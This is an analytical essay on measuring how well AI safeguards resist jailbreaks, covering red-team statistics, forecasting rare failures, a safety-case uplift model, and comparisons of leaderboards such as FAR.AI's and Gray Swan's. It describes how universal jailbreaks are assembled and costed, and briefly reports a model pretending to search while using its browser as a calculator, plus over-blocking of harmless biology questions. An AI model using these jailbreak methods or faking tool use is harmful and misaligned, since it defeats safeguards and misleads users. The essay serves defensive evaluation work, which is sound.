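### Why hours are not a sample size

Developers often report how many hours their testers spent, and a version of the same rule works for time. If testers find no break in T hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate of breaks is about 3/T per hour. For the roughly 1,000 hours spent on Fable 5, the limit would be about one universal jailbreak per 333 hours.

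The calculation assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, whoever is working and whatever they have already tried. Suppose finding a weakness takes one person 30 hours of continuous work. A hundred people who work 10 hours each will record 1,000 hours and never find it, while ten people who work 100 hours each might all find it. An hour from a specialist who can see classifier scores is also much more likely to succeed than an hour from a newcomer repeating published tricks.

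Readers could therefore learn more from a total if the developer also gave the number of testers, the longest time any of them spent and the dates on which they found new weaknesses. If testers were still finding new kinds of weakness in the final week, there are probably more to find.

Software testers can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of error. *STADS* (2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds of error seen exactly once by the total number of tests. If 10,000 tests turned up five kinds of error once each, that chance is about 0.05%. But this method also assumes random sampling. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), on testing software with streams of generated inputs, cites earlier work which found that existing estimates significantly understated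 the remaining risk.

### Forecasting from a small test to millions of uses

Users will send more prompts than developers can test, so some researchers extrapolate from test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how close each failed prompt came to succeeding. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Two prompts may both fail in a test even though one would succeed once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

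Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability reached by only one prompt in n. For example, Q(100,000) is roughly the success rate of the best prompt among 100,000.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
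3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts a nearly straight line for many distributions.
4. Fit a line, extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use and convert the score back to a probability.

As an invented example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a success rate p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a success rate of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line is straight, −ln p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The best of 100,000 prompts would then succeed about 1.7% of the time, although a test that tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have had no successes.

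Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a helpful-only model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

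The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is often tiny. They also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. When no test prompt worked more than half the time but a prompt in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

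Angell and colleagues directly estimated the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of the single sentence. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the unsafe version. The method took a twentieth to a tenth as many samples as ordinary testing. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers could not use it on most commercial models.

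*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the straight-line forecast. The line must stay straight up to the scale of real use, and the test must include every kind of task that matters there. If a dangerous kind of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, the forecast may be far too low. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) also warns about false positives when researchers infer the shape of the extremes from test results.

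Deliberate attackers create this problem because they invent kinds of prompt that no earlier test contained. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study adversaries who adapt. Their forecasts apply to large numbers of people who try roughly what the testers tried, and much less to an expert who looks for something new.

To estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use, a developer can start from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply and counted the failures. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. OpenAI predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search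 in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better for most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

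### Wording that each result supports

Kaur proposes that developers publish the strongest claim their test supports, along with the numbers behind it. The table applies this idea to safeguard tests, using invented results, and lists the most limited claim first.

| What the testers did | Wording it supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One team attacked for a fixed time and failed | "These testers found no break in this time, with this access." | Another team, or the same team with more time, succeeds |
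| The same team had broken most of a set of deliberately weakened systems | "The safeguards resisted a team that usually finds weaknesses of these kinds." | The system has a different kind of weakness |
| Five independent teams all failed | "A similar team would succeed at most 45% of the time, with 95% confidence." | A more skilled team succeeds and shares its method |
| 3,000 independent prompts from one source all failed | "Prompts from this source succeed at most 0.1% of the time, with 95% confidence." | Attackers use other prompts |
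| Testers extended the results of 1,000 prompts to 100,000 | "We forecast that the best of 100,000 similar prompts will succeed about 2% of the time, but the error could exceed a factor of ten." | Real use includes kinds of prompt that the test lacked |
| A new model answered a large sample of recent conversations | "We expect this failure in about 2 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, probably within a factor of five." | Use changes, or the failure is too rare to appear in the sample |
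| Any combination of these tests | Never "No jailbreak exists." | Someone finds one |

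## Turning test results into a release decision

Suppose a red team needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak. Whether that is long enough to justify releasing the model depends on things the red team cannot measure, such as how many people want to cause the harm and how long they will keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute wants developers to tie measured safeguard strength to levels of risk, so others can see why a test result led to a release or a delay.

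Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could do this with a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated level, with evidence for each claim. The safety case corresponds to the last of the institute's five steps.

### From claim to evidence

The top claim is that the protected assistant does not raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a threshold. Three claims support it:

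- The assistant can push the harm past the threshold only by helping novices along one known route, such as writing a computer virus.
- Along that route, the risk stays below the threshold while the safeguards and procedures are in place.
- The safeguards and procedures will stay in place.

Clymer and colleagues then break these down until each piece rests on a test, a policy or somebody's judgement.

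| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only one route matters | Experts' reading of the capability tests |
| The test requests match what attackers would ask | Expert judgement |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | A comparison of the two systems |
| Red-teamers are, on average, more competent than novice attackers | How the developer hires, pays and equips them |
| The assistant behaves in tests as it will in use | An argument that models cannot yet fake good behaviour reliably |
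| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's own written policy |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The same policy, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

A critic can now challenge each row separately. Most rows rest on judgement or a promise. The argument about faking is from May 2025, and it is weaker now that capable models can often tell when they are being tested.

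### From a red team's hours to a curve

The central measurement is how long it takes to bypass the safeguards. Each red-teamer receives the same set of harmful requests and may attempt them in any order, with any wording. A grader scores each submission, and the red-teamer moves on once the score is high enough. The developer then plots a curve for each red-teamer, showing the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent.

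The timing of a red-teamer's successes matters as well as the total. One red-teamer might get nothing for 40 hours, then find a technique that works widely and get answers to ten requests in the next five hours. Another might get ten answers at a steady pace over the same 45 hours, using a new trick for each. The first will probably get the next ten answers quickly, while the second will probably need another 45 hours.

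The hypothetical developer retrains daily on new attacks, which complicates the measurement. A real attacker could use only a few answers a day, so a jailbreak might stop working before it helped much, but a red-teamer with the same jailbreak could get through all the test requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore also retrains during the test whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled three requests, the most that experts think a novice could benefit from in one day.

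Each account ban adds a time penalty to the curve. A separate team sets the penalty by testing how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The developer doesn't actually ban the red-teamers, because that would interrupt their search for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. If the separate team needs four days to open an account, a red-teamer who would have been banned three times has 12 days added to the total. Some ways of getting an account are illegal, so experts have to estimate how much time those would save. The developer needs to test each set of identity checks only once.

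Finally, the developer combines the curves into a distribution of evasion times for any number of requests, and extrapolates it beyond the length of the test. If evading the safeguards clearly takes more time than the assistant would save, experts may be able to approve the release at this point. Otherwise, they need a way to estimate harm from these times.

### The uplift model

Uplift is the help an assistant gives an attacker beyond what other tools already give. Clymer and colleagues calculate it by comparing the expected damage per year with and without the assistant. In each case, the damage is

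R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where the integral runs over all possible values of t, from zero upwards, and

- R is the expected damage per year;
- a is the expected number of attempts per year;
- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt;
- t is the time an attacker invests;
- f(t) is the probability density of t, which describes how long attackers are willing to work;
- p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t.

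The integral is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. Only p(t) changes between scenarios. It is p_none without the assistant, p_pre with an unprotected assistant and p_post with a protected one. The uplift from the protected assistant is

U = R_post − R_none

Experts estimate a, D, f and p_none, and they use capability tests to estimate p_pre. The red team's curves supply the link from p_pre to p_post:

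p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as with the unprotected assistant, but later, because evading the safeguards adds to the working time.

The paper's equation for R_none mistakenly uses p_pre, the probability with the unprotected assistant. By the paper's definitions, it should use p_none. In one example, the difference is large enough to reverse a result.

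### An invented example

Suppose 20 people a year attempt some attack. The time they are willing to invest follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share still working after t days is e^(−t/30). Without AI, an attacker always succeeds after 150 days of work and never sooner. With an unprotected assistant, the attack takes 30 days and two requests a day, or 60 requests in total. The red team finds that evading the safeguards takes one day per request, so they add 60 days, for a total of 90.

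The expected number of successes per year is then

- without AI, 20 × e^(−5), or about 0.13;
- with the unprotected assistant, 20 × e^(−1), or about 7.4;
- with the protected assistant, 20 × e^(−3), or about 1.0.

The protected assistant adds about 0.9 successful attacks a year, and multiplying that number by D gives the added damage. If the developer had set its threshold at one extra successful attack a year, it could release the assistant. The equation as printed would give a baseline of 7.4 instead of 0.13, and the assistant would appear to prevent more than six successful attacks a year.

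The result depends heavily on the evasion time.

| Evasion time | Total time needed | Successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 30 days | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 10 days | 40 days | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 30 days | 60 days | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 60 days | 90 days | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 90 days | 120 days | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 120 days | 150 days | 0.13 | 0 |

Each extra 30 days of delay cuts the number of successful attacks by about 63%, so the first month prevents far more attacks than the fourth. Beyond 120 days, an attacker would do better without the assistant. The developer should then set the uplift to zero to avoid counting the assistant as preventing attacks that people would carry out by other means.

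The example is cruder than the paper's model in some ways. It treats success as certain on a fixed day, which is never true of real attacks. More than a third of its attackers would also give up within two weeks, too soon for the paper's model to count them as making an attempt.

Other simplifications are in the uplift model itself, where attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year. Attackers in the model make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number per day. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk.

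That is hardest for the assumption that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. An assistant might also make each successful attack more damaging, or attract people who would otherwise not have tried. The formula misses both effects because it uses the same a and D with and without the assistant. If the assistant in the example doubled the damage from each success, its added risk would rise from 0.9 to 1.9 times the original D.

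### Acting before the risk crosses the threshold

An estimate made before release soon goes out of date, so the hypothetical developer follows three policies. It tests before release and deploys the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working while the assistant is in use, and uses the results to update the curves and therefore the estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, it corrects the deployment within a month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

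Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily and then checked it with a simulation. In the simulation, attackers begin at random times, and a universal jailbreak appears at a chosen moment, after which the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster, unprotected pace. Averaged over many runs, the risk rises gradually because most attackers still have work to do. With the paper's example inputs, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that needs one month for repairs has a two-month margin.

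Other inputs can remove that margin. In the invented example, suppose the jailbreak lets everyone work three times as fast. If all progress carries over and everyone hears of the jailbreak immediately, the rate of successes triples at once, because the people closest to finishing finish sooner. The expected number of successes in the next 30 days is then about 0.8, compared with 0.08 in an ordinary month. Fixing the jailbreak within a week would limit the number to about 0.07. Allowing a month for repairs would be a poor policy here, even though the assistant passed its test before release.

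The simulation also holds the number and timing of attempts fixed after the jailbreak appears. This is probably too optimistic for a jailbreak that spreads on social media, because it could tempt people who had not planned an attack. But the printed pseudo-code seems to count an attacker's earlier progress twice, which would make the simulated risk rise too early.

The approach fails for harms that need little time. If an attacker can get an answer and use it the same day, a repair a month later would come too late to prevent the harm. Attacks that take less than two weeks don't affect the result at all, because the calculation assigns them zero probability of success.

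Harms that need few requests are also a problem, because evading the safeguards adds little delay. If the 30 days of work in the example required only three answers, and each took a day of evasion to get, the safeguards would reduce successes from 7.4 to just 6.7 a year. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of case is difficult to justify for such harms, and they leave fast harms as an open question. This limits the use of such cases in cybersecurity, where an attacker may need only one working exploit.

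### Testing the weakest premises

Even for slow harms, the case depends on the requests being representative. An attacker can get some answers from textbooks, search engines and less capable models without safeguards, and jailbreak the protected assistant only for the rest. If 40 of the 60 answers in the example were available elsewhere just as quickly, evasion would take 20 days instead of 60, and the expected number of successes would rise from 1.0 to 3.8 a year. Letting red-teamers choose the easiest requests first offsets some of this error, but nobody knows how much.

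The premise about red-teamers is better supported. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them a bonus for raising the estimated risk and drop the weakest performers. No red-teamer could own shares in the developer, since shareholders gain when it releases a model. These red-teamers should outperform most novices working alone.

A novice who copies a published jailbreak can evade the safeguards as quickly as the person who found it. After release, the red team can account for this by testing with jailbreaks already in circulation. Before release there may be none to copy, so the team's first estimate of evasion time is likely to be too high.

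The inputs that experts have to guess are the weakest part of the estimate. Safeguard tests cannot show, for example, how many days attackers are willing to spend. If the average in the example were 45 days instead of 30, the protected assistant would add 2.0 successes a year instead of 0.9 and would fail the developer's test, even though the safeguards and the red team's results had not changed.

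Measuring p_pre is hardly easier. Anthropic gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, but every plan contained critical failures. The trial shows that the model helped with planning, but not how likely someone would be to succeed after a month of real work. Anthropic says it is hard to infer from such results how much a model would help with a project lasting months.

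Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having no model. That seems right if the developer publishes a range of results and says which guesses, if wrong, would reverse its decision. A single figure would make the estimate look far more precise than it is. Choosing the most pessimistic value for every input would produce false alarms, and developers might then stop taking the model seriously.

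### The closest published case

No developer appears to have published a misuse case with a numerical threshold, an estimated number of attackers and an evasion curve. The closest is probably the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026.

The argument also depends on how long misuse would take. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months to build a biological weapon, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities largely intact. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, which introduced these safeguards in 2025, had explicitly excluded non-universal jailbreaks from their aims.

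Anthropic had forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. By February 2026 it knew of none that had become public since May 2025. It then considered other ways around the safeguards, including buying a jailbreak, stealing the model and misusing a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers. It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

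The forecast is reassuring only if attackers need help continuously. In the invented example, someone who needs 30 days of help and can get it one day in five would take 150 days, the same as without AI. But an attacker who saves up questions for the days when a jailbreak works would lose much less time. Anthropic says it is unsure whether a novice could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and that it would be less confident in its safeguards if so.

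Two of the premises in Clymer and colleagues' case have since looked weak in practice. One is that the developer will fix jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic reported in February that jailbreaks found by its bounty participants and outside red-teamers had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

The other is that the safeguards stay in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure, in its August Risk Report, that the blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so no review could catch misuse at the time.

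Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model. Its staff read the 62 high-risk conversations that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate red-teaming, along with a sample of the red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said it now considered other, similar problems more likely. A red team attacking the public product could not have found this gap. Because the ratings are words, readers cannot tell how much the risk had grown.

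*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that the August report formalises the risk from models with harmful goals of their own, but treats chemical and biological weapons less formally. The misuse case therefore still relies mainly on arguments made in prose.

### What the frameworks require

Most large developers have published a framework setting out when they will release a dangerous model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sorts models by the risk they would pose without safeguards. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta will release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the release decision.

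In an unusually concrete example, Meta says a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the biological requests in a set called BioTIER, and at least 40% under a range of typical attacks. Outsiders can check figures like these, but can infer little from them about how long the safeguards would delay an attacker. If a model gave unsafe answers to 60% of attacks and tries were independent, an attacker would get at least one unsafe answer in three tries about 94% of the time. That answer might still be too vague to use. Meta also says it may set stricter requirements for more dangerous models.

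Anthropic has moved away from fixed conditions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate protections before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once the required safeguards were running.

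The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own commitments. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. It commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The company reasons that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be true, but a promise to match past safeguards does not limit risk as models become more capable.

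Developers' criteria for acceptable risk are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, not how well the safeguards work, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

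Without a measurable threshold, much depends on who judges the argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

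## Testing released models from outside

Outside testers need the developer's consent to test a model before release, but anyone with an account can test it afterwards. Account holders can also learn some things that private testers could not. They attack the live system, with the classifiers and thresholds that customers encounter. They can try the same attacks on several developers' models in the same week, and repeat them a month later to see what has changed.

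An account holder can test only the finished product. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November 2026, before its public release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards running had refused these requests throughout, so a customer who sent them would not have found the problem.

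### The same attacks on four developers' models

FAR.AI released its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. To build it, Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. They adapted most of these because developers tend to block the exact wording of widely circulated attacks. Of the components, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 strengthen the attack, 17 change the form of the content, and 6 are fixed messages to send after the model's first reply.

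The blocks fit together in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer assemble another 500. It tried all 1,500 on each model in up to three rounds, run separately for each of its five domains. A combination reached the second round if it worked on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, and the third if it worked on at least half of 24 new ones. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then met FAR.AI's 75% threshold on the domain's full set of 72 requests.

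| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The red-teamer's experience greatly raised the success rate. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Both sets worked best in the same domains, so the red-teamer seems mostly to have improved attacks on weaknesses that a random search could already find. The red-teamer did not tailor the combinations to any one model, and an attacker who did would probably find more jailbreaks.

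FAR.AI also tested which subjects each developer's safeguards handled well or poorly. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had evidently worked on its biology safeguards. The expert set contained ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

FAR.AI also sent requests without a jailbreak, and the results help to explain this. The systems around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked between 80% and 100% of these plain requests in biology before the model could answer, but few or none in most other domains. Biology was also the only domain where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Other defences can also be effective. OpenAI's system blocked fewer than 3% of plain chemistry requests to GPT-5.6 Sol before the model could answer, yet FAR.AI found no universal chemistry jailbreak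 for that model either.

Grok 4.5 answered some dangerous requests without a jailbreak. When FAR.AI repeated each of its 180 technical requests ten times, Grok gave a harmful answer to 15 of them at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one, and Fable 5 for none.

### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated each average cost in the table by dividing its spending on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks that the random search found. Multiplying each average by that number gives the cost of the whole random search, only about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

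The $58 figure in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. The announcement overstates what that amount buys by describing an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The technical report lists no universal biology jailbreak for that model.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten variations on one idea are not ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues to 103 requests, and stops at the first combination that passes the 75% mark. The expected cost is

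C = c × (8 + 95s) × (N/W) × D

where

- c is the average price of one query;
- s is the average chance that a combination survives the first 8 requests;
- N is the number of combinations;
- W is the number of combinations expected to pass both stages;
- D is a correction, at least 1, that grows when the successful combinations share building blocks.

The first bracket is the number of queries per combination, which is 8 for every combination and another 95 for those kept after the first 8. FAR.AI chose 103 requests because that many can usually distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%.

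Suppose, for illustration, that a query costs 2 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the first stage, 50 out of 1,000 are expected to pass both, and D is 2. On average, the attacker makes 17.5 queries per combination, which cost 35 cents, and tries 40 combinations, so the jailbreak costs $14. Testing every combination on all 103 requests would raise the cost to about $82.

FAR.AI's estimates for the two kinds of attacker, leaving out biology, are as follows.

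| Model | Attacker who screens first | Attacker who tests everything fully |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102–206, depending on domain | $719–954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307–581 | $1,900–6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

These figures are more reliable for comparing models than for comparing domains. Cybersecurity was Grok 4.5's weakest domain by the simple average, at $24 per jailbreak, but for the modelled attacker who screens first, it is the most expensive of the four domains in the table, at $206. This may be because many of the successful cyber attacks were near-duplicates or only just passed the 75% mark.

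For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, W would be zero and the cost infinite. FAR.AI instead sets W to 3, the usual upper limit after a test with no successes, and gets $14,200 for both models in every domain. This is a lower bound on the average cost of searching this way, but a lucky attacker could pay less.

The floor is also hard to reconcile with the formula. When almost no combinations survive the first 8 requests, s is close to zero, and an attacker who screens should make about 8 queries per combination instead of 103. The floor for that attacker should be roughly $1,100, about a thirteenth of the floor for an attacker who doesn't screen, but FAR.AI gives the same figure for both. With the lower floor, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank first, but their lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in cybersecurity would shrink from at least 24-fold to at least twofold. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over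 a hundredfold" depends on the higher floor. The true cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 could still be far higher than $1,100, and perhaps no combination of these blocks works at all.

### How much the zeros prove

Up to 0.3% of randomly drawn combinations could still be universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, by the rule for tests without a success. In a pool of 100 million, that would be up to 300,000 jailbreaks. So many seem less likely because the expert set, which concentrated on the blocks that usually work, also contained none.

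The automated graders add some uncertainty. They missed about a quarter of the real jailbreaks on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, so Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors do not affect comparisons between models. That is reasonable for Gemini and Grok, but FAR.AI could not measure the miss rate for the better-defended models. It checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, counted none as a real jailbreak.

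Human labellers first classed five borderline GPT-5.5 answers as jailbreaks, but the graders had flagged none of them. Reviewers who saw neither verdict later agreed with the graders. Grading mistakes on borderline answers like these could hide a few jailbreaks, but are very unlikely to hide hundreds.

### A minimal standard

FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI argues that publicly described defences already let some developers withstand the attacks, so a developer whose model fails could have protected it better. It recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, and adding independent filters that check the whole conversation. It suggests that governments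 could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, and FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A government that used the standard as a purchasing rule would also need to limit how many harmless requests are blocked, because FAR.AI's attacks include no harmless requests. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology questions, including harmless ones.

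FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It had a prior connection with Anthropic, having attacked versions of the company's classifiers during their development. Readers of the leaderboard should know about this connection, although it doesn't explain the result for OpenAI.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

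FAR.AI's test used only static attacks, in which even the messages sent after the model's first reply were fixed in advance. This keeps the comparison fair, because each model faces the same attacks and nobody tries harder against one than another.

The drawback is greatest for the best-defended models, where Timm and colleagues note that static attacks tend to stall. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks for a later version because running a separate search for every combination and request would have cost too much. The omitted methods include the automated technique that AISI introduced in February 2026. FAR.AI's zeros are therefore compatible with AISI's record of finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

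Ranking models with adaptive attacks is harder, because the results depend on who attacked each model and for how long. A contest can reduce this problem by having many people attack models without knowing which is which. Gray Swan, a security company that had also tested Anthropic's early classifiers, runs such contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026. They broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

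Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, achieved any break. They averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people who found a working technique used it repeatedly. The average success rate of 2.8% is therefore a poor guide to what any one person can do, since a few participants probably had a much higher rate.

### Do the rankings agree?

As developers release new models, Gray Swan tests them on private benchmarks that use attacks from its contests. Its main figure for chemical and biological misuse is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards.

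| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical weapons help would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. A per-attempt rate is useful for comparing models, but one person could make either number of attempts in an evening.

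FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found OpenAI's models harder to break than Google's. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the summer, while Gray Swan tested their successors in November, so the two findings agree about the companies' efforts rather than about any one model.

The gap looks much bigger in FAR.AI's results, with no jailbreaks on one side and hundreds on the other. Google may have improved its safeguards in the meantime, but the scoring also affects the size of the gap. FAR.AI doesn't count a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests but does count one that works on 76%. Gray Swan's percentage changes with every break, so small differences between models remain small in its results.

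Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which tests whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. The harmful requests cover offences that almost everyone condemns, including those involving child abuse, weapons and cyberattacks.

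A model can do well on FAR.AI's test and poorly on an index like this one if its developer blocks too much. Results from BioTIER, the set of biology requests that Meta uses in its framework, show how much the weighting can matter. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in early November, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous requests and answered 56.7% of the harmless or borderline ones, while Grok 4.7 refused about 80% and answered about 98%. Grok would lead 89 to 78 if both measures counted equally, but Opus would lead 91 to 84 if refusals of hazardous requests counted four times as much. Neither weighting is right for everyone, since a hospital and a biosecurity agency would reasonably choose different ones.

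How a tester treats open-weight models, which anyone can download, can also change a ranking. Artificial Analysis runs these models on its own computers without safety classifiers, because a determined attacker could do the same. It tests closed models through their developers' services, with whatever protections those include. This fairly compares what an attacker can obtain, but the developer's hosted version of an open model may have more protection than the version tested.

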